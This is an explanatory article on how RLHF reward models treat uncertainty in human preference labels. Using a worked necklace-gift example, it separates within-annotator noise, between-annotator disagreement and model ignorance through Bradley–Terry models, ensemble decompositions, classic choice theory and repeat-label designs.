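# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in human preference labels

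## Preference labels, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

A preference label is one annotator's recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt. Companies that build AI assistants collect these labels in large numbers because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response helpful, but most people can pick the better of two. The companies use the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences.

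Some reward model scores are uncertain because annotators disagree and because the models encounter prompts unlike their training data. A common check is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. A large difference may arise because a person chooses inconsistently, because people disagree with one another, or because the models lack data on that kind of input, so it does not by itself show that human values are uncertain. Telling these causes apart takes a little statistics, starting with how labels are produced.

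### From a pair of responses to a score

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compare each pair, and each records which response is better and whether the difference is slight or significant, or calls it a tie. One of the prompts is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints extracts from the two responses to it. One is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and amounts to saying that it depends on the person. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, three to five annotators give each response its own score from 1 to 5, and the gap between the scores serves as the preference.

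Four labels make the arithmetic awkward, so suppose that 100 annotators each compared the two necklace answers once, with no ties, and that 60 chose the short one. The prompt and answers are real, but the 60–40 split is invented.

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

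P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance, a margin of 0.405 means 60%, and a margin of about 2.2 means 90%. A reward model that describes the necklace pair perfectly would therefore score the short answer 0.405 higher than the long one.

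Training consists of adjusting the model to make this loss as small as possible over n labels:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The lower the probability the model gave the chosen response, the more a label adds to the loss. On the 100 necklace labels, predicting 0.6 for the short answer gives an average loss of 0.673. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.693, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.984, because each of the 40 dissenting labels then adds 2.3 to the total. The loss is lowest at 0.6, the share of annotators who preferred the short answer, so minimising it moves the model's prediction towards that share.

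That holds only if the developer keeps all 100 labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to take a majority vote first. A 60–40 split and a unanimous verdict then become the same label, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the reward margin grows.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if only this layer is trained, training is equivalent to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. They also point out that labels can determine only differences in score. For example, adding 10 to every score doesn't change any predicted choice.

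The formula also has no term for the annotator. It uses one score per response for the whole annotator pool (the people who supply the labels). A prediction of 0.6 is a forecast of the next label from that pool, and it does not show why the forecast is not 1.

### Three explanations for a 60–40 prediction

Perhaps the same person would answer differently on different occasions, which is within-annotator noise. Imagine 100 identical annotators who each find the necklace question close to a toss-up and pick the short answer six times in ten. If they all answered again next week, about 60 would still pick the short answer, but about 48 of the 100 would have changed their answer.

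The annotators may instead have different but stable preferences. Sixty of them like brevity and would always choose the short answer, while 40 want the full list of factors and would always choose the long one. This is between-annotator disagreement. If each person has labelled the pair only once, the record looks the same as it would if everyone wavered.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to differing tastes. They read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements were partly due to things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. Length, the issue in the necklace pair, played a part in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs. This is good evidence that reasonable people could differ over most of these pairs, but weaker evidence about whether the same person would give the same answer twice, which nobody can learn by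 reading the responses.

The remaining explanation is model ignorance, meaning that the model lacks information about how the annotator pool would answer. Suppose nobody has labelled the necklace pair and the training data consist mostly of programming questions. The reward model will still produce a number for the necklace answers, and that number might well be 0.6, even if all 100 annotators would prefer the short answer. Asking them would remove this uncertainty, whereas asking another 100 people about a pair that already stands at 60–40 would mostly confirm that split.

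### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty about an outcome aleatoric when more data of the same kind would not remove it, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference by comparing the question of whether a coin will land on heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because even a perfect model of the coin can give only probabilities. They add that the boundary depends on how one sets up the problem, since a new piece of information about each case can turn one kind of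 uncertainty into the other.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when it is possible to decline to answer or to collect more data first. More labels can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but they do little for uncertainty that comes from chance, as in a coin toss. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who must bet on a single outcome immediately and knows only that its probability is one half.

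A single predicted probability is not enough to tell whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely. In both cases, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is one half. The two cases differ only in the range of probabilities that were averaged to get that number. Researchers train several reward models because a single one does not provide such a range.

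### Ensembles and their spread

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task with deliberate differences between them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, calls ensembles the predominant approach for reward models and lists ways to build them. The simplest is to train each member with a different random seed. Some teams also give each member its own resample of the labels, in which some labels are repeated and others left out. Training several full-size reward models takes a lot of compute, so many teams share one pretrained language model across members and train only small separate parts, such as output layers or sets of low-rank adapters (small sets of weights added inside the network).

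Ensemble spread is how far the members' predictions for the same input differ. If K members give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄, the usual measure is the standard deviation:

spread = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

All the members of the ensemble have to fit the same labels, so their predictions should be similar where there are plenty of relevant labels. Where there are none, nothing makes the predictions agree. In practice, the spread of the predictions also depends on how noisy the labels are and how many there are.

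The formula can exaggerate how much members disagree, because labels fix only differences in score. Say one member scores the two necklace answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. The spread of each answer's score is about 7, but both members predict the same choice with the same probability. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that pulls all scores towards zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. A simpler solution is to compare margins or predicted probabilities instead of raw scores.

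Researchers have used ensembles in this kind of work since well before chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They used three reward predictors, each trained on its own resample of the labels. To choose the next comparisons, they generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

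They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers completely at random. They argued that people keep making mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, whereas in the Bradley–Terry formula the error rate approaches zero as the margin grows. With this assumption, the predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(margin), so it always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. They did not measure the 10% rate, and they used it for every person and every pair.

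Christiano and colleagues described their method for choosing questions as a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. They tested it with artificial labels that followed the true reward exactly, so inconsistent answers from one person or disagreement between people cannot explain the worse performance.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a probability p that the next annotator will choose the short necklace answer. Let Y be 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

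Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

On the right-hand side, E and Var stand for the average and the variance over the members. A few lines of algebra confirm the sum. The first term equals the average of p minus the average of p², and the second equals the average of p² minus the square of the average. The averages of p² cancel, which leaves p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p̄. (For this to work exactly, Var(p) has to divide by the number of members, and not by one less as in the formula for spread.)

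The term E[p(1 − p)] represents the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one of the members were exactly right and we knew which. Var(p) represents the epistemic part and measures how much the members' predictions differ.

The other standard split uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Here the split is:

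h(p̄) = average of h(p) over the members + mutual information between label and member

Mutual information is how much one more label would reveal, on average, about which member is right. If all the members make the same prediction, the label cannot be evidence for one over another, so the mutual information is zero.

The ensembles in the table below all have a mean prediction of 0.5, so the mean alone does not distinguish them. Each has a total variance of 0.25 and a total entropy of 1 bit.

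| Members' predictions | Variance (aleatoric + epistemic) | Entropy in bits (aleatoric + epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.469 + 0.531 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.167 + 0.083 | 0.721 + 0.279 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 1 |

In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) interpret the two terms through prediction error. If one half of the ensemble with members at 0.1 and 0.9 is right, but we don't know which, the best prediction is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Someone who knew which half was right would predict 0.1 or 0.9 and reduce the expected error to 0.09. The difference, 0.16, is the error that comes from not knowing which half is right. Replacing squared error with a logarithmic penalty gives the entropy split.

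The row with evenly spread predictions represents the coin about which nothing is known. Oddly, both splits give it less epistemic uncertainty than the ensemble with two confident camps. Hüllermeier and Waegeman see this as an argument against using variance to measure ignorance.

The variance and entropy splits can also rank cases differently. Two ensemble members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have the same Var(p), 0.01, as two that predict 0.1 and 0.3, but the mutual information is 0.029 bits for the first pair and 0.047 for the second. Sale and colleagues prefer variance because they think shifting all the predictions by the same amount should not change the epistemic uncertainty. The choice made little difference in their tests on image classifiers. They trained networks on pictures of clothing and then showed them handwritten digits, and the two versions of the epistemic term detected the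 unfamiliar images about equally well (0.882 for variance and 0.895 for entropy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Researchers first wanted these splits for choosing which data to collect. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the mutual-information term to pick questions, including questions about which of two items a person prefers. Their rule selects inputs where the overall prediction is uncertain but each candidate model makes a confident prediction, so the models disagree. A rule based on total uncertainty can keep selecting the noisiest cases, where each new answer provides very little information.

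*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) works out both splits for a type of neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its own weights. It tests them on three small artificial problems, over 150 rounds of data collection. Choosing data by the epistemic term gave clearly better predictions than choosing by the total on two of the problems, and about the same on the third, where the two measures rose and fell together. However, these were toy problems with known noise, which makes them very different from necklace advice.

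Suppose the training data include all 100 labels for the necklace pair and thousands more on similar questions, and every member of the ensemble predicts 0.6. These formulas then split the variance into 0.24 + 0 and the entropy into 0.971 + 0 bits. The second terms, which represent ignorance, are zero, as they should be. But the 0.24 would be the same for 100 people who waver as for two settled camps of 60 and 40, because each member predicts a single number for the whole pool.

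*RewardUQ* states that the Bradley–Terry model assumes all the randomness is in the draw of the label and none is in the score. Some researchers relax this assumption by giving each response a bell curve of possible scores. As the curve gets wider, the predicted preference probabilities move closer to 0.5. The width can differ between responses, but it does not show whether the variation came from one person judging differently on two days or from two people disagreeing on the same day.

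## Deciding what the uncertainty is about

Whether the uncertainty about the necklace pair is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what we want to predict and what information we have. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the role of information with a fair die. The next roll is random to someone who knows only that the die is fair, but someone who could measure its starting position and every rotation could work out the result in advance and would have no aleatoric uncertainty. The choice of what to predict matters just as much, and preference labels offer at least three candidates.

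### Three things to predict about one pair

Two imaginary pools of people could each produce the 60–40 split. In the wavering pool, everyone picks the short answer 60% of the time. In the settled pool, 60 people always pick it and 40 never do. Real pools are probably closer to a mix of the two. For example, if 60 people pick the short answer 80% of the time and the other 40 pick it 30% of the time, the overall rate is again 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3).

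Suppose a developer wants to predict the next label from a randomly chosen annotator, as a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to do. Within-annotator noise, between-annotator disagreement and epistemic uncertainty all make that label harder to predict, but more labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Once the model correctly estimates the share at 60%, the variance of the next label stays at 0.24 in all three pools.

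The developer might instead want to know the share itself, meaning the average chance that a member of the pool picks the short answer. The share is a fixed number, so someone who knows it is 60% has no uncertainty left about it, even though they still can't predict the next label. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies this standard to language models that rate outputs in place of human experts, so a model that correctly predicts that the pool is evenly split has made no error.

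For the share, only model ignorance counts as uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. If annotators come at random from a large pool that splits 60–40 and each labels the pair once, the typical error after n labels is √(0.24/n), which is about 4.9 percentage points after 100 labels, 2.4 after 400 and 0.5 after 10,000. Noise and disagreement still affect how many labels are needed for a given accuracy. In a pool that splits 95–5, the typical error after 100 labels would be only 2.2 points.

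Finally, the developer might want to predict the answer of one particular annotator, Maria. Her own inconsistency still counts as uncertainty. Disagreement between annotators now matters only because the developer doesn't know which group Maria belongs to, and the right labels can remove that ignorance. In the settled pool, a single label from Maria is enough. In the mixed pool, the developer needs a series of labels from her to learn whether she is an 80% person or a 30% person, and some noise remains even then. In the wavering pool, more labels from Maria would never improve on 60%.

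Labels from other people are much less useful here. Ten thousand of them would leave the prediction for Maria at 60%, unless the developer also had information linking her to one of the camps, such as her choices on similar pairs. Whether more labels would help therefore depends on whose labels they are.

The table gives the variance that remains after unlimited labels, including unlimited labels from Maria in the last row.

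| What the developer wants to predict | Wavering pool | Mixed pool | Settled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next label from a random annotator | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share of the pool choosing the short answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next label from Maria | 0.24 | 0.16 or 0.21 | 0 |

### Giving the model the annotator's identity

The difference between the top and bottom rows comes from knowing who is answering. Let p_a be the chance that annotator a picks the short answer. The variance of a label from a random annotator splits like this:

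Var(Y) = E[p_a(1 − p_a)] + Var(p_a)

The algebra is the same as in the variance split for ensembles, but here the average is over annotators instead of reward models, so Var(p_a) measures how much the annotators differ. The split is 0.24 + 0 for the wavering pool, 0 + 0.24 for the settled pool, and 0.18 + 0.06 for the mixed pool.

Gruber and colleagues treat the annotator's identity as an omitted variable, meaning one that influences the labels but is missing from the data. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and call everything else epistemic. If the only input is the pair of responses, all 0.24 is aleatoric in every pool. If the annotator's identity is also an input, a model can learn to predict disagreement between annotators, so the aleatoric part falls to an average of 0.18 in the mixed pool and to zero in the settled one.

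Even partial information about the annotator can help predict the label. Gruber and colleagues give the example of occupation coding, where trained staff read a survey respondent's short description of a job and assign it a code from an official list. Experts from different institutes chose the same code 57% of the time, while experts from the same institute did so about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute. Much of the disagreement depended on where the experts worked, probably because colleagues pick up the same unwritten rules, so a model given the institute could predict some of it.

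Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. A reward model that takes the annotator's identity as an input needs data on each annotator, and it has none for a new one. Gruber and colleagues say that this may require a large number of labels from each person.

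The averages also hide people who are harder to predict than the pool as a whole. Suppose 80 people in a pool always choose the short answer and 20 toss a coin. The short answer's overall share is 90%, so a model that ignores identity assigns everyone a variance of 0.09. That is too high for the 80, whose variance is zero, and far too low for the 20, whose variance is 0.25. With a yes-or-no label, a single probability determines both the best prediction and the variance, so a model that has the wrong probability for a person will usually have the wrong variance too.

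### A three-way split of the variance

Lail gives a formula that has a separate term for each of the three sources. It applies to numerical scores. Each annotator has a settled score for a response, "the score they would settle on given unlimited care", and each label they give is that score plus some random noise. The variance of the next label from a random annotator is:

Var(label) = σ̄² + E[τ²] + Var(m)

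Here σ̄² is the average variance of one person's scores when they rate the same response repeatedly (within-annotator noise). The variance of the settled scores across the pool is τ² (between-annotator disagreement), and E[τ²] is its expected value given the data so far. The pool's mean score is m, and Var(m) is the remaining uncertainty about that mean (model ignorance).

Suppose four annotators score the short necklace answer out of 10, and their settled scores are 9, 7, 5 and 3. The mean is 6 and the variance of the settled scores is 5. Each person's scores vary from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise variance is also 1. A developer who has no labels yet, but happens to know both of those variances, thinks the mean is about 6, give or take 2, which makes Var(m) equal to 4. The variance of the next label is then:

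1 + 5 + 4 = 10

After 100 labels, each from an annotator picked at random, the uncertainty about the mean falls to about 0.06, but the total falls only to about 6.06 because the noise and the disagreement are unchanged. If the developer cares only about the pool's mean, nearly all the uncertainty is gone. Enough labels from one known annotator would reduce the variance in predicting that person's scores to 1.

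Now imagine a different pool in which all four people have a settled score of 6, but each person's scores swing from day to day with a variance of 6. A random label from this pool also has a mean of 6 and a variance of 6. If each person scores the answer only once, we can estimate the sum σ̄² + τ² but not its two parts separately. When Maria gives the answer a 9, she may think it deserves a 9, or she may think it deserves a 6 and be in a generous mood.

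Strong assumptions can sometimes substitute for the missing data. If a large pool's scores form two clumps, around 3 and around 9, and we assume that noise in one person's scores follows a bell curve, then disagreement between people explains the clumps better than noise does. Choices between two responses give only a share, such as 60% preferring one response, so there is no distribution of scores to check for clumps.

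Lail accepts this limitation because noise and disagreement are both aleatoric and the method uses only their sum. For categorical labels such as choices, the method merges the two from the start, which gives the entropy split that researchers use for ensembles. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the pool and decide where more expert labels would help. It is not enough for a developer who wants to predict Maria's answers or to know whether two versions of the assistant would please more people than one.

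The formula also assumes that noise averages out, so that the mean of many scores approaches the mean of the settled scores. Slips in a choice between two options don't average out. Suppose the settled pool splits 60–40 in favour of the short answer, but everyone clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. The share of labels for the short answer then approaches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. In a pool that splits 90–10, the same error rate would produce 82%. Gruber and colleagues derive this result for labelling errors in general and show that the bias grows as the true split becomes more lopsided. More labels give a more precise estimate of the 82%, so a developer who wants the 90% also has to know the error rate.

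### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the problem goes beyond a failure to name the target. They say machine-learning researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several quantities, which may coincide in special cases but generally don't. The table shows four meanings of "aleatoric" that they distinguish. The necklace figures are invented, and they use variance where the paper uses entropy.

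| Quantity that researchers have called aleatoric | Necklace example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the training labels | Crowdworkers split 60–40 | 0.24 |
| Variation in the labels used for evaluation | The company's own experts split 90–10 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty the model would still have after unlimited data | An overly simple model ends up at 70% | 0.21 |
| Average uncertainty of the current ensemble members | Half predict 50%, half predict 90% | 0.17 |

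"Epistemic" is also ambiguous. It can refer to how much a model's predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, to uncertainty about the model's parameters, or to the mutual information between the next label and the parameters. Uncertainty about parameters doesn't always affect predictions. For example, reward models whose scores differ only by a constant predict the same preferences.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing some quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each action for each possible value of z. The uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that the person can achieve given what they currently believe:

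uncertainty = minimum over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

Squared error gives the variance and a logarithmic loss gives the entropy, as in the two splits for ensembles. On this view, whether variance or entropy is the better measure depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Other decisions lead to other measures of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant must show one of the two necklace answers, and the loss is 1 if the next person would have preferred the other one. If the predicted probability that they prefer the short answer is 60%, the best action is to show it, and the uncertainty is the expected loss of 0.4. Now take an ensemble in which half the members predict 55% and half predict 65%. Finding out which half is right would not change the decision or reduce the expected loss, because the short answer is the better choice either way. If the two halves instead predicted 40% and 80%, the average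 would still be 60%, but finding out which half is right would reduce the expected loss from 0.4 to 0.3.

Bickford Smith and colleagues keep part of the old distinction. They divide uncertainty into a reducible part, which is the expected fall in loss after unlimited new data, and an irreducible part, which is what remains. Making this division precise requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the way of gathering data. Suppose a developer knows that the settled pool splits 60–40 and wants to predict Maria's answer under squared error. If new labels come only from anonymous strangers, the reducible part is zero. If they come from Maria and the model can use her identity, the full expected loss of 0.24 is reducible.

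Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic batch instead. This still requires the model to predict what the new data will be like, and the prediction may be poor. The standard formulas for ensembles also rely on predictions that may be poor. If every member of an ensemble predicts 60% for the necklace pair because they all learned the same irrelevant pattern from programming questions, the formulas put the epistemic uncertainty at zero, even though all the annotators might prefer the short answer.

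Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the mutual-information term on models simple enough for exact calculation. With few observations, it was often a poor estimate of how much the model's uncertainty would eventually fall, but it improved with more data. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. They suggest that this is why the term can work well for choosing which data to collect next even when it is a poor measure of how much is left to learn.

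Gruber and colleagues agree that two categories are too few and that the boundary depends on context. They also warn that total uncertainty is not always the sum of its components. In ordinary linear regression, for example, the variances from noise and estimation error add, but their contributions to the width of a prediction interval do not. Unlike Bickford Smith and colleagues, they keep the word "aleatoric", which they define as the true variance of the outcome given the inputs, whatever model is used. Bickford Smith and colleagues call this data dispersion and keep it separate from a model's uncertainty.

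The overly simple model in the table shows why the separation is useful. It predicts 70% for a pool that splits 60–40. That prediction implies a variance of 0.21 for the next label, but the true variance is 0.24. The model's expected squared error is 0.25, because being wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.01. Under the definitions of Gruber and colleagues, the 0.24 is aleatoric and the ten-point error is epistemic. More labels won't remove that error because the model can't learn the right answer, so "epistemic" doesn't always mean "reducible with more data".

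Calling uncertainty "aleatoric" doesn't always mean that nothing can be done about it. Gruber and colleagues object to defining it as irreducible uncertainty, because the word "irreducible" makes people think only about sample size and forget that they can also choose what data to collect. For example, a company planning a labelling project can decide to record who gave each label. If it discards that information, disagreement that it could have predicted looks like chance.

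Gruber and colleagues' definition seems better for describing a pool of annotators, since a 60–40 split is a fact about the annotators that doesn't change when somebody trains a worse model. Bickford Smith and colleagues' approach is more useful for deciding whether to pay for more labels, because it is based on what those labels would change.

### Thurstone, Luce and McFadden on why choices look random

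Psychologists and economists faced a version of this problem long before reward models existed. Their formulas for choice include a random element, and they have explained its source in different ways.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, attributed the uncertainty to the person judging. He wanted to measure things like the quality of handwriting, which have no physical measure. He noted that the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. In his model, the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

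Let S_A and S_B be the typical impressions of two specimens, σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of their fluctuations, and r the correlation between the fluctuations. Thurstone's law is:

S_A − S_B = x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here x is the share of judgments favouring A, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. A 60% share gives x = 0.253. If both fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, the two specimens are 0.358 apart.

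The correlation matters because some moods affect both impressions. Thurstone noted that a judge who feels generous may rate both specimens a little higher than usual. These effects partly cancel when the judge compares the specimens. With a correlation of 0.5, the same distance of 0.358 would produce a 64% share instead of 60%. A very good specimen can also make the other look worse, and this contrast effect lowers the correlation.

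Thurstone's law of comparative judgment first applied to one person who judged each pair many times. He then extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, which is how companies usually collect preference labels. He noted that this required a new assumption, that impressions across the group also follow a bell curve. He thought the assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A group is split in this way if some people consistently prefer brevity and others consistently want the full list of factors.

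Thurstone also saw that these judgments had no right answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he explained that the shares in his formula are shares of similar judgments, not correct ones. The 40 dissenting necklace labels are therefore not necessarily errors.

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist Duncan Luce treated choice probabilities as the starting point and assumed that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option can be given a positive value v such that the probability of choosing A over B is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). Writing v as e^r turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Luce's theory does not require impressions to fluctuate, and it does not explain why a person's choices are probabilistic.

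The economist Daniel McFadden attributed the randomness in people's choices to what the researcher cannot observe. In the transport research magazine Access, McFadden describes drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to build a practical model of choices between separate options, such as ways of travelling. People's tastes vary, and for any set of costs and other features, the distribution of tastes has a tipping point where people switch from one option to another. The researcher doesn't know each person's tastes and so can predict only probabilities, even if everyone has a definite preference.

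The necklace pair fits this account easily. Suppose every annotator has a limit on how much they are willing to read about gift jewellery, and always prefers the long answer if it falls within that limit and the short one otherwise. If 40% of annotators have a limit above 356 words, 40% will choose the long answer. Each annotator would make the same choice every time, and the 60–40 split would come entirely from a characteristic that the researcher did not record.

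In the standard form of McFadden's model, a person's utility from option A is V_A + ε_A, where V_A is the part the researcher can explain and ε_A is the part the researcher can't see. The person picks the option with the higher total. If the unseen parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the chance of choosing A over B is σ(V_A − V_B). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so a good fit to it doesn't show whether annotators waver or have different tastes.

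In *The New Science of Pleasure*, McFadden (2013) wrote utility as U(x, z, r), where x stands for the goods, z for things like the person's experience and circumstances, and r for basic personal characteristics that shape tastes, such as genes. McFadden included r to analyse differences in taste that researchers do not observe. The basic Bradley–Terry reward model has no term corresponding to r.

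Thurstone's account and McFadden's can overlap. A researcher could in principle record the generous mood that makes Thurstone's judge inconsistent and use it to predict some of the inconsistency, much like the person who measures the die. But if nobody records the annotators' moods, the two accounts differ on what happens when the same person judges the same pair again. If the split comes only from stable tastes, the person will repeat the first answer, and if it comes from fluctuating impressions, the person will sometimes switch.

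## Collecting labels that can separate noise from disagreement

Asking the same people to make the same comparison twice should therefore show whether a 60–40 split comes from wavering or from settled tastes. Many labelling forms also require a choice, so some annotators may have no preference between the two necklace answers and still have to click one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which of these explanations each kind of label can rule out.

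### Three pools with the same labels

In their model, every annotator has a stable type, which covers whatever stays the same about a person from one judgment to the next, such as their tastes or how they read the instructions. The type sets the probabilities that the person strictly prefers the short response, strictly prefers the long one, or has no strict preference. The last case includes seeing a tie, refusing to answer and finding the two responses impossible to compare.

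Two numbers summarise annotator a. The lean, d_a, is the chance of strictly preferring the short answer minus the chance of strictly preferring the long one, so it runs from −1 to 1. The chance of having no strict preference is u_a. Three quantities then describe the pool:

- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average of d_a.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of d_a.
- α, the share with no strict preference, is the average of u_a.

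Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator with no strict preference tosses a fair coin when the form has only two buttons. A randomly chosen annotator then picks the short answer with probability (1 + μ)/2, so if 60% pick the short answer, μ is 0.2.

The wavering pool and the settled pool both have this value of μ. So does an indifferent pool, in which everyone strictly prefers the short answer 20% of the time and tosses a coin the other 80%. The short answer then gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the labels. The long answer gets the other 40%, even though nobody in this pool ever prefers it.

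| | Wavering pool | Settled pool | Indifferent pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate preference μ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Share with no strict preference α | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Two different annotators disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Short / no preference / long, on a form with a third button | 60 / 0 / 40 | 60 / 0 / 40 | 20 / 80 / 0 |

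On a two-button form, annotator a picks the short answer with probability p_a = (1 + d_a)/2. This makes τ four times as large as Var(p_a), the earlier measure of how much annotators differ. The mixed pool (60 people at 80% and 40 at 30%) has a τ of 0.24. (Lail's τ² is a similar quantity for numerical scores.)

### What single forced choices leave open

Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices from anonymous annotators determine μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy:

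0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a 60–40 split, α can be anything up to 0.8, and τ can be anything up to 0.96 − α. On a graph of τ against α, the possible values form a region with four corners, and the three pools in the table are at three of them. In the pool at the fourth corner, 20% of people always prefer the short answer and the other 80% never have a preference.

The first half of the proof shows that no pool can lie outside the region. If a person has no strict preference with probability u_a, the size of their lean, |d_a|, is at most 1 − u_a. Averaging over people gives the first limit, |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Because d_a lies between −1 and 1, d_a² is no larger than |d_a|, so its average is also at most 1 − α. The variance τ is that average minus μ², which gives the second limit, τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

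The second half constructs a pool for every point inside the region. For example, when α = 0.3, one pool consists of annotators who each prefer the short answer 45% of the time, prefer the long one 25% of the time and are undecided otherwise. Here μ is 0.2, and τ is 0 because the annotators are all alike. In a second pool, 45% of annotators always prefer the short answer, 25% always prefer the long one and 30% never have a preference. This pool has the same μ and α, but its τ is 0.66, the maximum. Drawing half the annotators from each pool gives a τ of 0.33, and other proportions give every other value between 0 and 0.66. All of these pools produce a 60–40 split.

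Collecting more anonymous forced choices doesn't help distinguish the wavering pool from the settled pool, because both generate labels with exactly the same probabilities. For any statistical test based on these labels, the chance of mistaking the wavering pool for the settled pool and the chance of the reverse mistake add up to 1. At least one of these error rates must therefore be 50% or higher, even with ten million labels.

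### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labels identify τ. If we score a choice of the short answer as +1 and a choice of the long one as −1, the product of each person's two scores is +1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't.

For annotator a, each answer averages d_a. If the two answers are independent once we know the person's type, their product averages d_a². Over the whole pool, the product therefore averages μ² + τ, and subtracting μ² leaves τ:

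τ = average of (first answer × second answer) − μ²

The right-hand side is the covariance between the two answers. In the settled pool the answers always match, so their product averages 1 and τ is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. In the wavering pool they match 52% of the time, so their product averages 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 and τ is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.

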